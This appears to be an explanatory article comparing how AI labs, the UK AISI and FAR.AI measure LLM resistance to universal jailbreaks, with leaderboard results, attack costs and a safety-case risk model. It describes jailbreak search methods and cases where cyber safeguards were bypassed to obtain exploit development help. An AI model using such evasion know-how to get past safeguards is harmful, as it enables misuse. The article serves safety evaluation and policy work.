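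OpenAI already measures some of its own testing in computing time. For GPT-5.6, it reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chips, on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it estimates 200,000. The lower figure covers only one part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. OpenAI also says its attack software has become more efficient, so a GPU-hour now covers more searching than it used to. GPU-hours, like hours of expert time, can therefore represent different amounts of testing at different times.

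The jailbreak testing section of the Astra system card covers OpenAI's own searches, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and work by four private red-teaming companies, but it contains no results from AISI. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyber exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. The four companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the companies spent, so their results can't be compared with AISI's timings.

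## Can AISI's results be used to compare developers or guide decisions?

AISI doesn't offer its results as a ranking. It declines to call any model safe or unsafe, and it says its *Trends Report* illustrates broad trends and does not "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

Yet the same report describes large differences between companies' safeguards, which it attributes mostly to effort. Both positions can hold, because showing that a difference exists takes far less evidence than ranking developers. A ranking would have to distinguish a system that took five hours to jailbreak from one that took seven, and single searches are much too noisy for that.

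Ranking developers is even harder than ranking models. AISI says the differences between systems partly reflect which ones a company chooses to give its best safeguards, so one developer could be selling both a very well protected system and a very poorly protected one.

AISI gives no reason for leaving out the names. Neither does the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), although it says the report will inform policy and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". AISI may worry that companies would stop volunteering their models if they expected a bad public score, or that naming the weakest system would show attackers which one to target. But it does sometimes name models, as in its published evaluation of GPT-5.5.

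Anonymity limits who can act on the results. After the 2024 test, the developers that the AI Security Institute had briefed could fix their models, but a hospital choosing between the five models could not have used the results to decide which to buy.

### What a fair comparison needs

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. A fair test would have to use the same kinds of request on every system, since jailbreaking a model can take hours for biology and minutes for other subjects. It would also need equivalent versions of each product, with the same layers of defence switched on.

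Testers would also need the same access to every developer's system. If they could see one developer's classifier scores but not another's, they would probably break the first system sooner, and the more open developer would look worse. The testers attacking each system should have equal skill and an equal budget of time or money. Success must also mean the same thing for every system, because getting a model to answer one question is much easier than getting it to finish a long task.

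AISI's published results don't meet these conditions. In 2024 it used a different attack on each model, and since then its access has depended on what each company agreed to give it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published a comparison of named models on 29 July 2026. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Developers usually compare a new model with their previous one, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure enough. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems, or use its results to decide which models need more testing.

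In the test described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. There were 72 harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

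An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and then on 24 others. It ran the full set only for attacks that had worked on at least half the requests both times.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
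|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI also checked its automated grading against 600 replies its staff had labelled by hand. The grading wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the grading found.

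This is much better evidence for a ranking than AISI's timings. With 1,000 random attacks per model, chance is very unlikely to explain a result of 63 against 18, let alone 63 against none. The conditions differed slightly, but the main difference favoured the two weaker models. FAR.AI ran those two at their highest reasoning setting, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, and first screened the two stronger ones at a medium setting. The test doesn't show which of the two stronger models is better defended, because both scored zero.

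The models' ranking also depends on the subject. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so a leaderboard covering only random attacks on biology would have shown all four tied.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking of the models. FAR.AI got $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably. Excluding biology, the estimate was between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The headline claim that both models were jailbroken for under $300 is therefore true of Gemini only on the simpler measure. Gemini's typical cost ranged from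 $285 to $3,300 under different assumptions about how attackers screen their attempts, but the ranking never changed.

The $14,200 is a lower limit that FAR.AI calculated from its failed attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000, since a higher rate would very likely have produced at least one success. FAR.AI converts that rate into a cost. More failed attacks would have raised the figure, so it partly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried.

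It also applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI used. The attacks were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to a model's replies, which rules out methods like the automated one AISI published in February 2026. FAR.AI tested chat replies, not models carrying out tasks with tools, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Its costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI treats the test as a minimum standard, which an insecure model may still pass. A model that fails is missing defences that other companies already use.

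### How GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

A test that finds no universal jailbreak can be weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing so far, often within hours. Some of them got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and they appeared to leave its cyber abilities intact. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following week and found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts.

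Both results can be right because AISI had advantages that FAR.AI lacked. AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, and it could change its attack in response. FAR.AI also tested a later version, after OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. Those fixes may explain part of the difference, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The results for GPT-5.5 differed in the same way, with FAR.AI finding nothing and AISI breaking its cyber safeguards in six hours.

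Which result matters more depends on the decision. A company worried about casual misuse by its customers can learn a good deal from FAR.AI's test, since most customers who try an attack will use an easy, familiar one. A government worried about skilled and patient attackers should give more weight to AISI's result, though even those attackers would lack the inside information that AISI had.

Neither result is enough to decide whether a company should release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers throughout that chain. It based its decision on a fuller internal report, which it hasn't published. To judge a decision like this, outsiders would need to know how much a jailbreak raises the chance of serious harm.

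### From hours to risk

AISI proposed a general procedure in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's principles have five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers it has in mind.
2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, including evidence from outside testers.
4. It plans regular retesting, since new jailbreaks may appear after release.
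5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and preferably lets outsiders criticise its reasoning.

The fifth step is the hardest, because the principles don't say how many hours of resistance are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to decide. Three of its six authors were at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

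The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests were answered against hours spent. The time taken to find the first universal jailbreak leaves out most of this information, including how long the jailbreak keeps working.

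Account bans are tested separately. During the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them each time it would have. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamer's time for every ban. If a red-teamer would have lost four accounts and each takes three hours to replace, the developer adds 12 hours. This would fill a gap in AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, which switched bans off and could only predict their effect. The developer then combines the red-teamers' curves into one estimate of how long attackers would need.

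Inside access is less of a problem here than in a ranking. For this argument, the red-teamers only have to be at least as capable and well informed as the novices, so that their times don't exaggerate how well the safeguards work.

The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. It calculates risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The developer estimates this risk without the AI system, with an unprotected version and with the protected version. The uplift is the risk with the protected version minus the risk without any AI.

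The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice using the unprotected version would have a 5% chance of success after 10 days of work, and evading the safeguards for the same requests would take another 20 days. With the protected version, the novice would reach a 5% chance only after 30 days, and many people would have given up by then.

The same evasion time can therefore mean very different levels of risk. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people attempt some kind of attack each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1.1% chance with its full help. The safeguards take seven hours to get past, and anyone who gives up sooner gets no help.

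| Expected successful attacks a year | 2 of the 100 persist | 60 of the 100 persist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unprotected AI | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Protected AI | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Added by the protected AI | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The protected system adds about one successful attack every 50 years if two people persist and one every 20 months if 60 do, but a red team would report seven hours in both cases.

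Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and a single seven-hour delay is unlikely to deter someone prepared to work that long. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert, and the safeguards would also deter more people if the delay kept recurring. If the developer blocked each jailbreak after a week and each replacement took seven hours to find, a six-month project would lose about 180 hours.

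The imaginary developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a limit set in advance, and it keeps testing after release. If new attacks threaten to push the risk over the limit, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time for the one-month response. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach wouldn't work for harms an attacker could cause within days.

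### The weakest inputs

Red-teaming can measure how long it takes to evade safeguards, but it can't show how many people would try or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate those numbers. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so the experts would have few past cases to go on. The estimated risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so if the experts underestimate attempts by a factor of ten, the risk will be underestimated by the same factor.

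Attackers' willingness to persist also depends on what other models are available. Few people will spend seven hours on a well-defended model if they can jailbreak a similar one for $58. The well-defended model would then add little risk, and its developer could make a sound safety case even if attackers got help from other models.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. But once someone posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without finding their own, and news of an easy method might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. To account for shared jailbreaks, they propose that red-teamers keep searching social media and black markets after release, so the developer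 learns of a new method about as soon as attackers do.

Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. A developer that triples each of three uncertain inputs to be safe could end up with an estimate 27 times too high.

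A developer could avoid guessing the number of attackers by working backwards from the limit. In the invented example, suppose the limit is 0.1 added attacks a year. If 2% of attackers persist, it would take 500 attackers a year to reach the limit. Experts may find it easier to say whether the real number is near 500 than to estimate it. But if 60% persist, 17 attackers a year would be enough to reach the limit.
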